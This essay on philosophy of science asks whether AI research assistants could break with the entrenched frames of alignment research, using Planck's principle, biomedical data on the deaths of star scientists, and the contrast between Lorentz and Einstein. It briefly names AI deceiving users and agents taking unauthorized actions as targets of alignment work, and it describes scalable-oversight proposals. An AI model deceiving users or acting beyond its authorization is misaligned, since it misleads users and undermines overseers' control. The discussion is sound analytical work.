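# Whether AI research assistants could act as a new generation free of entrenched frames

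## The hope for a new generation, and why AI systems are a doubtful case of it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers and users intend. AI systems have begun to do some of this work, and according to *What just happened?*, a post by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, Anthropic has pushed hard over the past year towards automating it. Part of the appeal is speed. Some people also hope that AI research assistants could drop assumptions that established researchers cannot let go of, as newcomers to a science supposedly do. But the systems learn from the field's own writings, so they may inherit its assumptions along with its knowledge, and then work within those assumptions faster than anyone has before. It is an open question which of these views is closer to the truth, and for which kinds of system.

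### Planck's remark

The hope goes back to the physicist Max Planck. Looking back on his career, he wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", rather than because they are persuaded. People now call this Planck's principle. The usual English version is a little harsher than what he wrote. *Science Quotes by Max Planck*, from Today in Science History, prints the German, which uses the verb *pflegt* ("tends to"), so Planck was describing what usually happens.

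The cynical explanation for why opponents hold out until they die is self-interest. Mercier (2014), in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, attributes some of the popularity of Planck's remark to the idea that well-established scientists have an incentive to resist a theory that would make their life's work worthless. Thomas Kuhn gave a more charitable explanation in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He thought that older scientists resist because they are confident that the existing theory will eventually solve its remaining problems, and that science needs this confidence because without it nobody would stay with a hard problem for long. The confidence is sometimes justified. For sixty years Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth), and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750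 Clairaut showed that the law was right and that the mathematics used to apply it had been wrong.

Kuhn also thought that most scientists can be won over in one way or another, so how much scientific change depends on older scientists dying is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from biomedical fields that lost a leading figure.

Planck was writing about how a new idea gains acceptance. The generation in his sentence grew up with the idea but did not invent it. The hope for AI also depends on a claim about where new ideas come from, which Kuhn makes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He observes that the inventors of a new paradigm have almost always been very young or very new to the field. Being "little committed by prior practice", they are more likely to notice that the old rules have stopped working. He admits in a footnote that this generalization is a cliché and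 badly needs systematic study. An AI research assistant might be useful for judging other people's new ideas or for producing its own, but the second role is much more demanding.

### What a frame is, and some that alignment research may have

A frame is the set of shared assumptions that define what a field counts as a problem, a method and a solution. It determines which experiments seem worth doing, before there are any results to argue about. In Kuhn's example from the history of optics, eighteenth-century physicists followed Newton in taking light to be a stream of material particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had not done.

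One frame in alignment research treats alignment as the removal of named bad behaviours, such as deceiving a user. Researchers build a test that counts how often the behaviour happens, change the training, and treat a better score as the solution. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, note that people in AI safety often present such harmful outputs, from toxic speech to agents taking unauthorized actions, as "the alignment problem" itself. They object that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, so working through a list never produces a fully aligned system. A defender might reply that no engineering test covers every use of a bridge either. That reply assumes that the untested cases resemble the tested ones, and people working within a frame tend to miss assumptions of this kind.

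A second frame treats alignment as the problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than they are, which the field calls scalable oversight. Three proposals were in circulation around 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, many systems that imitate people combine to do what no single one could. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help a person evaluate the work of a stronger system. *What just happened?* suggests that the three may well be equivalent. All three assume that human judgement, suitably assisted, can continue to steer the system.

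Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) give a third example in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They argue that most alignment research imagines humanity facing one superintelligent system that must have the right goals. If the future instead holds large populations of interacting systems, much of that work may be about the wrong thing.

Frames are easiest to see in the options they leave out. According to *What just happened?*, Paul Christiano, whose writings did much to shape the field in the late 2010s, argued for research on ordinary AI systems, built without any new insight into what intelligence is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wanted that insight first. Yet both sides seem to have assumed that a theory of intelligence would mainly help someone build a safe system from scratch. That left little room for using such a theory to align the ordinary neural networks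 that other people were going to build anyway. The post argues for this neglected option, and its account of the history may be slanted to suit it. Still, it shows how two camps can disagree in public for years while sharing a premise. Dropping such a premise is a reconceptualization. Rearranging the existing ideas while keeping the premise is recombination, and the two are difficult to tell apart.

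Researchers dispute whether alignment has one settled frame. Many call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not agree on its basic problems or on what would count as progress. *What just happened?* describes a dominant "pragmatic alignment" paradigm, built on arguments about marginal impact and a reluctance to criticize powerful people. Arb Research reviewed the field in 2025 and found many agendas running in parallel, though it concedes that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Kuhn's history suggests that both descriptions could be right. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as experimenters, but nearly all of those views drew on the same picture of nature as particles in mechanical motion.

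### How a language model comes to know a field

Most of a language model's information about alignment research comes from pretraining. Its developers take a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

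The model picks up alignment research by learning to predict text, without anyone teaching it the subject. Suppose that many papers contain a sentence beginning "To find out whether the system deceives its users, we", and that nine in ten of them go on to describe a test with a score. The best possible predictor then gives that continuation a probability of nine tenths, whether or not it was wise to proceed that way. The model also picks up more than stock phrases. Much of a field's frame lies in its concepts, and *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) points out that models end up reconstructing recognizably human concepts in order to encode such regularities efficiently.

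*Against All Likelihood* (2026) makes the general point that likelihood, the quantity this training maximizes, is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. The main reply it considers is that a model with enough data would see every correlation under every condition and so reach the truth anyway. The paper answers that the world keeps producing new conditions. This answer seems strong in alignment, because the systems people worry about most do not exist yet, so no text records how they behave.

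Post-training then turns a raw predictor of text into a model that follows instructions, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This gives frames a second way in, through what the graders consider a good answer. Anthropic explicitly aimed to make its early assistant models "helpful, honest, and harmless", so one of the alignment field's own ideas of a solution directly shapes a model of this kind before it does any alignment research. Rewards can also come from outcomes that a computer checks, such as a won game or a valid proof. Some people place more hope in this kind of training because something other than human opinion sets the target.

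Finally, a model can read while it works. Its pretraining text ends at a knowledge cutoff, so it has to search for anything later. Jimenez and colleagues describe research systems in which one component retrieves the literature, others write and run code, and another checks for inconsistencies. A research agent therefore typically reads the field's literature twice, once in training and again at the start of each project. But it misses most of what researchers know and never publish. A new student in a laboratory, for example, hears over lunch which published results her colleagues quietly distrust.

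### Four things a newcomer may bring

A young scientist may have nothing to lose, may not yet have absorbed the field's assumptions, may bring knowledge from elsewhere, and may differ from the other newcomers. These four properties occur together in people, so it is hard to tell which of them helps the field. AI systems can have some of the properties without the others, which makes it possible to test them one by one. A model whose training text ends before some discovery has absorbed the old assumptions and nothing later. A program that learned a board game from its rules alone had no human examples to absorb. The research agents of 2026 have no careers but have absorbed the whole published canon.

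A model has no salary, tenure case or published position to protect, which could matter a good deal in alignment. *What just happened?* argues that the wish to stay close to "power, money, and ideological security" keeps researchers from considering alternatives. Its author cites having once voted down a post on the subject, probably for fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. A model has no such fear on its own account. But if Kuhn is right, people also hold to a frame because they are confident it will work. A model could pick up that confidence from text without having a career, and the companies that train models do have interests to protect.

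**Assumptions not yet absorbed.** On this property the comparison with a new generation looks weakest. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, argues that training to predict a dataset locks a system into the vocabulary of that dataset. His example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found that they fell with height above the Thames. Farr took this as evidence that noxious air collects in low places. The low districts were in fact closer to contaminated river water. A model trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak very well, but the records had no column for a microorganism in the water. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument from Planck's own work in 1900. Classical physics had produced a prediction that observation flatly contradicted, and Planck had to propose a physical possibility that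 the theory did not contain, which neither deducing consequences from it nor generalizing from data would have given him. (It is a slightly awkward case for the newcomer theory too, since Planck was by then in his early forties and a professor.)

However, knowing an assumption is different from being committed to it. Einstein knew about the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, and discarded it. Henri Poincaré had much of the same mathematics but, according to Djajadikerta, could not bring himself to give up the ether. A language model has also learned from the writing of a field's dissidents, including people who think the whole field went wrong. So if somebody has criticized a frame in writing, the model may well contain the arguments against it, but it might not use them unless someone who already suspected the frame prompted it to.

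The case for AI is strongest on its access to knowledge from other fields. Darwin took ideas from Lyell's geology and Malthus's economics, and language models are trained on text from nearly every field. Even *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) describes the promise of AI as exploring knowledge at a scale no human can match. Despite his doubts, Djajadikerta thinks AI could search across disciplines for ideas with the same structure, just as the same equations describe heat flow and electrostatics.

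Jimenez and colleagues accept the breadth but question what it produces. They borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term "the adjacent possible" for whatever is latent in existing knowledge. They think AI is superb at exploring it, but that creating new conceptual frames remains a human job. This division seems too sharp, because Darwin reorganized biology by building on existing ideas. But having those ideas was clearly not enough, since plenty of his contemporaries had also read Malthus.

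**Differences among members.** A generation is useful partly because its members do not all pursue the same hypothesis. Singer and Garzino Demo give the history of peptic ulcers as an example. Researchers had two hypotheses about their cause, stomach acid and bacteria. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on that hypothesis nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for it. A more uniform community might have abandoned the hypothesis entirely.

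Copies of one model are about as uniform as a community can get, because they share every parameter. Different instructions or some randomness may change the surface of their answers more than the assumptions behind them. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because systems trained on the same text may settle on the same methods and favour the same kinds of result, as Jimenez and colleagues warn. *Against All Likelihood* proposes asking a model for several perspectives and keeping what they have in common. That might filter out idiosyncratic errors, but it would not remove a premise that every perspective shares, and would probably make that premise look better supported.

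Singer and Garzino Demo are more hopeful. They do not see the benefits of diversity as specific to humans, and think that teams of AI agents could divide the labour as scientific communities do, with some agents staying close to the evidence and others pursuing unlikely ideas. But they think existing multi-agent systems do not fully have the kind of diversity their argument requires.

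## What happened in biomedical fields when leading scientists died

The death of a leading scientist helps to separate the four newcomer properties. It removes the person a newcomer would have to challenge, and its cause is often unrelated to whether that person's ideas were running out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used 452 such deaths to test Planck's principle in academic biomedicine.

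### How the comparison worked

The three economists started from 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant American workforce. A scientist could qualify through large grants, high citation counts, many patents, membership of a national academy or a prestigious early-career award. Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61, and 185 of them died suddenly.

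Azoulay and colleagues then defined each star's fields by subject rather than by citations or co-authorship, which were among the things the study was meant to measure. They took each paper from the star's last five years on which the star was last author, the position that the head of a laboratory normally occupies in the life sciences. They used an algorithm from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to find articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. Each of the star's papers, together with its related articles, counts as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, had 12 such papers, and the one on how budding yeast forms spores had 72 related articles. These subfields are very small, with an average of about 76 articles when the star died.

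For every subfield that lost a star, the researchers looked for comparable subfields whose star was still alive. The matching paper had to come from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and its star had to be of similar age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. This gave 3,076 subfields that lost a star and 31,142 that did not, and publication in the two groups followed similar paths until the deaths. The researchers estimated the effect of a death by taking the change in the subfield afterward and subtracting the change in the matched subfields over the same period, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

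After a star scientist died, scientists who had never written a paper with the star published 8.6% more articles per year in the star's subfields (β = 0.082), while former co-authors published 20.7% fewer (β = −0.232). The model uses the logarithm of the expected number of articles per year, so the percentage change is 100 × (e^β − 1). Because the co-authors had produced only about 11% of the articles in these subfields, total output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew over time, and grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, followed the same pattern.

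The growth in newcomers' papers was greatest among highly cited work. Azoulay and colleagues ranked articles by the citations they eventually attracted, compared with all biomedical articles from the same year. After a star's death, the number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% rose by about 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%. The number in the bottom half hardly changed. Citations are an imperfect sign of quality, but a rush of opportunists writing minor papers would have mainly increased the number of rarely cited ones.

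### Who came in, and what they changed

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive, rather than from the star's old rivals. These newcomers were not especially young. Just over 1% of the articles in these subfields came from scientists publishing for the first time. This may be an undercount, since the data leave out trainees who never obtained a faculty post, but the pattern looks more like established scientists moving in from other fields than a new generation growing up with a new idea.

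The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on literature from outside it. The number of articles that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite its literature did not increase. The new papers also tended to cite more recent work and to combine keywords that nobody had combined until recently.

It is much less clear whether any of this changed a frame. Azoulay and colleagues chose biomedicine as a field of what Kuhn called normal science, the ordinary work researchers do inside a settled frame. They caution that the entrants did not necessarily overturn anything their subfields believed, and describe the result as many small revolutions in which new ideas arrive without eclipsing the old ones. That sounds more like recombination than reconceptualization. So the best evidence for Planck's principle comes from normal science,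 which Planck probably did not have in mind, since he had lived through the quantum revolution.

The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and imprecisely estimated in the fields of older stars. This also fits badly with the popular version of the principle, which says that a field advances when its older leaders die. Perhaps outsiders had already begun to discount a leader who was close to retirement.

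Science as a whole did not obviously gain either. The entrants published no more in total than before, so they were shifting effort from other subfields. An earlier working paper by Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". The published version calls the implications for welfare ambiguous, because a dominant figure may also give a young field the shared methods it needs to make progress.

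### What had kept the outsiders away

Very few of the 452 stars were in a position to block their competitors' grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results, so such blocking is unlikely to explain them.

The star's eminence mattered much more. After the death of a star with an above-median number of citations, work by non-collaborators rose by about 13%, compared with about 4% for stars with fewer citations. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging a luminary had been enough to deter outsiders. This seems plausible, but the data don't show why outsiders had stayed away. Some may have had no fear of the star but expected the star to solve the best problems first.

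A star's death did not always open the field, because the star's collaborators remained. When the more eminent stars died, entry rose by about 22% in subfields whose articles were loosely related and by only 7% in tightly focused ones. Entry also rose less where the researchers in a subfield formed a close-knit group who often wrote papers together, and where the star's co-authors had served on NIH panels. These differences are all in the same direction, but several are not statistically significant, and Azoulay and colleagues present them as correlations.

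### Persuading the people already there

Planck's remark is about persuasion, which the study of leading scientists' deaths hardly addresses. The study shows that a field can change when new people enter it, whatever its existing members believe. *Planck's Principle* (1978), by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, examined the separate question of whether older scientists can change their minds, using the reception of Darwin's theory among British scientists.

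The great majority of scientists had accepted evolution by 1869, ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Among them, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they accepted it, but the minority who still held out were almost ten years older on average. An article in Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, puts the number of scientists at 78 and reports that age had no influence on acceptance, which is a slight overstatement given the holdouts. Still, age would have to matter much more than this to support Planck's principle that new theories win acceptance as their opponents die.

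There is similar evidence from other fields. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) found that year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in economic historians' acceptance of statistical methods. According to the article in Hektoen International, older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones.

Scientists eventually accepted all of these theories, and the evidence for each was strong. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists lose too much by ignoring a real paradigm shift once it has emerged, whereas ordinary ideas compete in a crowded field where standing counts for more. If that is right, the two sets of findings are compatible. Established scientists may accept a new theory when the case for it is overwhelming, while outsiders with merely promising ideas may still prefer to avoid fields those scientists lead. A study of theories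 that scientists accepted would miss ideas that never got far enough to gather the evidence they needed.

### Age and disruptive research

In May 2026, Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans revived the case for youth with a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scientists who had published between 1960 and 2020. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that the researchers distinguished novelty, which means connecting work that nobody had connected before, from disruption, which means replacing older ideas. As scientists' careers lengthened, their work became more novel and less disruptive. The average age of the papers they cited also rose by about a month for every year of career. Wu told Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, that young scientists from abroad lack certain kinds of knowledge and attachment, "but this is their advantage".

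Much depends on how one measures disruption. The disruption index counts later papers in three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only the references (k). The score is (i − j) / (i + j + k). The idea is that a paper has displaced its predecessors if people cite it without also citing them.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index measures citation habits and little else. A paper cited by only three others can score 0.33, well on the disruptive side, if two of the three cite none of its references. They also reexamined the country data from the study by Cui and colleagues, which had pointed to China and India as young scientific workforces that produce disruptive work. Iraq and Nigeria score highest in those data, with more than 56% of their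 2010 papers counted as disruptive, compared with 27% in China, although the average career age in the three countries is almost the same. This suggests that the index is picking up something other than innovation, such as the citation habits of small and poorly funded research systems.

Cui and colleagues also claimed that the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 caused a lasting shift towards citing older literature. Larrègue and Gingras extended the data series and found that references had been getting older since long before 1994 in both Britain and the United States, with no visible break that year.

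Following the same scientists through their careers does not avoid all of these problems, though a defender could say that it avoids most of them and that comparisons between countries are the weakest part of the study. An older scientist who cites famous old papers will score lower even if the new idea is just as new, because later authors are likely to cite those papers too. The criticism also applies to Azoulay and colleagues, who used a related index to judge that the entrants had not radically disrupted their subfields. Their main results do not depend on that index.

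*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* provides better evidence in favor of youth. It traced new ideas through the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, rather than through citations, and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas. But the papers most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author. The study also measured who uses recent ideas, not who originates them, and the evidence on who makes discoveries is mixed. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites work by the philosopher K. Brad Wray in which middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries.

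Some of the apparent effect of age may also come from staying with the same institution, topics and collaborators. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the ageing research, found that scientists who changed institution, took up new topics or worked with younger co-authors cited newer work than their peers did. This is only a correlation, since restless people may be the ones who make such changes. But it fits the evidence that, after a star scientist died, the people who renewed the subfield were mostly experienced scientists from outside it.

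### What an AI system would need to play the same part

Knowledge from elsewhere is the best supported of the four newcomer properties. Having nothing to lose also has reasonable support if it means not being deterred by the local leader, though the entrants did have careers at stake. The evidence on unabsorbed assumptions is harder to interpret. The entrants had not spent years in the subfield, but they were trained biologists who shared the wider frame of their science, which may be why they did not replace it. None of these studies tests whether differences among the newcomers helped.

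A language model's broad training gives it much of the outside knowledge that the entrants had. To do what they did, it would have to apply that knowledge to a field's central questions without someone first telling it where to look. It would also have an advantage over them, because a biologist who enters a new subfield has to neglect an old one, whereas a company can run another copy of a model.

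It is more doubtful that AI research assistants would be free to enter new fields, because they usually work on what their users give them. So far, scientists who use AI seem to have concentrated on a narrower range of topics. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* summarizes a study of 41.3 million papers by Evans and colleagues. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. The people using these tools had careers to consider, so the result does not show what an autonomous system would choose. It does suggest that making research easier will not automatically spread it into neglected areas.

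Somebody also has to take up an AI system's ideas. The outsiders in biomedicine could win grants, run experiments and publish until others in their subfield had to take notice. An AI system needs a person or organization to do much of this for it. If a field's established researchers choose the system's questions and decide which answers deserve a follow-up, it is in a position more like that of the star's collaborators than the outsiders. In alignment research, those researchers often work for the companies that build the systems. The Darwin case gives some reason to think they would accept an unwelcome idea if the evidence for it were overwhelming. An idea that was only promising would probably do better with a funder outside the existing circle, or with a scientist from another discipline who used the AI system to learn the field quickly and then began working in it.

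## How to tell a new frame from a new combination

The outsiders who renewed biomedical subfields seem to have left the wider frame of their science unchanged. A surprising proposal from an AI system might likewise only rearrange old ideas, and it takes some care to tell this apart from a change of frame. Between Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Albert Einstein's special relativity, almost nothing except the frame changed. The two theories use the same equations, but only Einstein gave up the idea that there is one true time.

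### One set of equations, two ideas of time

In the late nineteenth century most physicists took light to be a wave in the ether, a medium thought to fill all space. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so it should also be moving through the ether. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tried to detect this motion by sending light out and back along two perpendicular arms of equal length L. If the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v, parallel to one of the arms, the round trip should take 2Lγ²/c along that arm and 2Lγ/c along the other, where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is slightly more than 1, but they did not find this difference.

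Lorentz suggested, as George FitzGerald had a little earlier, that motion through the ether shortens objects by a factor of γ in the direction of motion. The first arm then has length L/γ, and both trips take 2Lγ/c. He had some reason to expect this, because electric forces change with motion and the forces between molecules might change in the same way, but to many physicists it looked like a patch. By 1904, after other experiments had also failed to detect the earth's motion, Lorentz had arrived at a general pair of equations:

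x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

An event has position x and time t for an observer at rest in the ether, and x′ and t′ for an observer moving through it at speed v. Henri Poincaré corrected some remaining mistakes in Lorentz's theory in 1905, and Einstein published his own derivation of the equations that year.

Lorentz regarded t as the true time and t′, which he called local time, as a mathematical device. Poincaré gave local time a physical meaning in 1900. Passengers on a very fast train, for example, might synchronize a clock at the back with a clock at the front by exchanging light signals, assuming that light takes equally long in both directions. If the train is moving through the ether at speed v, light takes ℓ/(c − v) to catch up with the front clock, where ℓ is the length of the train, but only ℓ/(c + v) to return. The passengers therefore set the front clock slow by half the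 difference, which is roughly ℓv/c². The term vx/c² in Lorentz's equation comes from this error. Poincaré still thought that clocks at rest in the ether showed the true time and that the passengers were making a mistake they could not detect.

Einstein used almost the same procedure, but he took the exchange of signals to define what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time, instead of calling the result a mistake. He then assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and that light always travels at c, however its source is moving. The equations follow from these assumptions without assuming any forces that squeeze objects.

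Suppose the train moves at 0.6c, so γ = 1.25, and the track is at rest in the ether. Two lamps 300 metres apart along the track flash at the same t. Light takes about one microsecond to cover 300 metres, so the flashes differ in t′ by 1.25 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.75 microseconds, with the lamp further forward flashing first. Lorentz and Einstein agree that the passengers' clocks will record this difference. Lorentz would say that the flashes really were simultaneous and the clocks are misleading, while Einstein would say that they were simultaneous for someone on the track but not for the passengers, and that there is no further fact about who is right.

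| In the equations | Lorentz | Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed through the ether | Speed of one observer relative to another |
| t | The true time | The time for one observer |
| t′ | A useful fiction | The time for another observer, equally valid |
| Shortening by γ | Motion changes the forces that hold an object together | Observers disagree about when the two ends of an object are in place "at the same time" |

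Solving the equations for x and t gives x = γ(x′ + vt′) and t = γ(t′ + vx′/c²), which have the same form as the originals with the direction of motion reversed. Each observer can treat the other as moving, and no measurement reveals who is at rest in the ether.

Historians describe the relationship between the theories differently. *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* treats them as competing interpretations of the fact that the laws of physics keep their form under these equations. Hirosige says that the theory of Lorentz and Poincaré was not equivalent to relativity "as properly understood". Both views seem defensible, since two theories can predict the same result for every measurement but differ about what exists.

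Kuhn thought that relativity was an especially clear example of a scientific revolution because it introduced no new objects. Physicists still talked about time, length and mass after Einstein, but the words no longer meant quite the same thing. Kuhn was comparing Einstein with Newton. His point is even clearer when Einstein is compared with Lorentz, because their equations were also the same.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

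The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three ways in which people and programs come up with new ideas. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means finding out what the mostly unstated rules of an accepted style of thinking allow. Transformational creativity means changing or dropping one of those rules, so that people can have ideas that the old rules excluded. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, earlier called such ideas "impossibilist".

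Her example of a transformation is benzene. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and no amount of searching under that rule would have produced a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene was a ring opened up aromatic chemistry. Lorentz's work on the ether is closer to exploration, although of a very high order. He kept the rule that there is one true time and found out how much a theory obeying it could explain. Combination and exploration count as recombination here because both leave the frame unchanged, while transformation counts as reconceptualization.

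Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Some researchers go further and regard transformation as exploration of possible sets of rules. *The transformational creativity hypothesis* discusses how to make Boden's idea precise enough to test, which according to the paper would require rethinking some basic assumptions about computational creativity. For now, anyone assessing an AI system's proposal will need rougher tests.

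### Four tests

The following questions are a reasonable start:

1. Does the proposal drop an assumption that all its existing rivals share?
2. Does it change which questions are worth asking?
3. Does it lead to an experiment that nobody previously had a reason to run?
4. Did the system get there without someone leading it?

One test is whether an idea drops an assumption that competing ideas share. Relativity does well because it dropped the assumption of one true time, which Lorentz, Poincaré and the supporters of other ether theories all held. A new method of scalable oversight would do badly if it still relied on assisted human judgement, however ingenious it was.

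*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) offers a mathematical version of this test. Suppose a theory uses parameters p to make predictions f. If changing one parameter leaves every prediction unchanged, all the derivatives ∂f/∂p for that parameter are zero, and the theory may contain something it does not need. The earth's speed through the ether is such a parameter in the completed version of Lorentz's theory. The paper uses "reinterpretation" to mean finding a theory that makes the same predictions with less structure. None of the fourteen automated discovery systems it surveys does this, from programs that fit equations to data to the AI Scientist, which produces whole machine-learning papers. The survey covers only the methods their developers published, so it does not rule out that some of the systems could learn to do it.

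An assumption can also be worth keeping even though no measurement detects it directly. In an artificial physical model that the paper describes, five changes had no effect on any measured prediction. Only one was a true redundancy. The other four were symmetries, each with a conserved quantity such as electric charge, so a program that deleted everything undetectable would have deleted four conservation laws. Making each change by different amounts in different places, and checking whether it was still undetectable, distinguished the redundancy from the symmetries.

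Dropping assumptions is also easy if what remains doesn't have to be useful. For example, a simplified model that maps every state of a chaotic system to zero predicts its own future perfectly, because its state is always zero. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that this model passed a standard check for simplified models on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but failed on all 129 when the check also required it to describe chosen measurements of the original system. An equivalent proposal in alignment would drop the assumption that developers can specify what they want from a system, but offer them no alternative.

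The mathematical version applies to a narrow range of cases. When the paper applied it to the dispute over whether dark matter or a modified law of motion explains the rotation of the galaxy NGC 3198, there was nothing for it to remove, because the two theories fit the data differently and ordinary comparison could decide between them. Proposals in alignment research seldom make predictions precise enough for derivatives, so in practice someone has to list the rivals and look for the assumption they share, which is difficult for people who share it too.

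**Changing the questions.** Kuhn argued that a new paradigm changes which problems a field regards as legitimate. One such problem was the stability of Lorentz's contracted electron. Max Abraham pointed out in 1904 that the electron's own electrical repulsion would make it unstable, and Poincaré added a special pressure to hold it together. Einstein's theory did not need a force to produce the contraction, so physicists no longer had to find one. *Reconsidering Experiments* describes Einstein's abandonment of the ether as partly a clever way to avoid the blind alleys of nineteenth-century research.

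Relativity also made some questions more pressing. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, which makes little sense if observers disagree about what is happening at the same instant. Einstein spent much of the next ten years on a replacement. But Poincaré, who kept the ether, had also sketched a theory of gravity in 1905 to fit the new equations. So a change in the questions is good evidence of a new frame, but not proof.

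Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks that questions matter most. In *The Einstein AI model*, he argues that current models are like excellent students who answer what they are asked, while breakthroughs come from asking what nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using to edit genes. Their proposal raised a great many new questions. Yet applying a known mechanism to a different purpose sounds like combination in Boden's sense, which suggests that a proposal can do very well on the test of raising new questions without dropping any deep assumption.

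**New experiments.** Relativity does less well on this test than one might expect, because no experiment can decide between it and a rival that makes the same predictions. But a theory can give people a reason to run an experiment that its rival only allows. Later in 1905, Einstein concluded that a body loses mass E/c² when it gives off energy E of any kind, and he suggested checking this with radium salts. Poincaré attributed mass only to electromagnetic energy, so he would have had less reason to try this.

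The experiment may come long after the proposal. Physicists proposed the charm quark because it would make certain unwanted processes cancel out in their theory, and experimenters found it only later. According to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, at least four of eight episodes in which someone formed a new concept in particle physics began with a mathematical argument of this kind and no measurement. So it would be a mistake to reject a proposal because it does not immediately suggest an experiment. In alignment, though, mathematical arguments are usually much weaker, so an experiment is probably more necessary.

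**Getting there unaided.** This tests the system rather than the idea. If a person effectively supplied the idea, it gives little reason to expect more from the system. From the mid-1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed a family of programs called BACON, which recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the data the original scientists had used. They programmed BACON to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first. Boden thinks the real breakthrough was asking whether nature followed mathematical patterns at all, and that the programs were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions".

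A language model can receive this kind of help in less obvious ways. The answer may be in its training data. A user may name the assumption to drop in the prompt, or a researcher who already knows what a good idea looks like may pick one out of hundreds of outputs.

Boden describes one case in which nobody could have led the system to its result. Researchers at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, to design oscillator circuits in real hardware. One circuit worked as a primitive radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The researchers had not asked for a radio, and the result depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in. The program selected only for oscillation, so the researchers had to work out that the circuit was a radio. A radically new idea is not much use if neither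 the system nor its users recognize it.

### Whether human breakthroughs are combinations too

A sceptic could say that this holds AI systems to a standard that people do not meet either. By 1905 Lorentz had published the equations. Poincaré had described how to synchronize clocks with light signals, and written in 1898 that people have no direct intuition of whether distant events are simultaneous. Physicists could have assembled much of relativity from work already in print.

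Large studies of published papers also support the sceptic. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked at which pairs of journals 17.9 million papers cited together. The highest-impact papers tended to combine mostly conventional pairings with a few very unusual ones. Shi and Evans (2023) found that surprising combinations were associated with high impact and arose most often when researchers from one discipline published for readers in a distant one. This fits the evidence from biomedicine.

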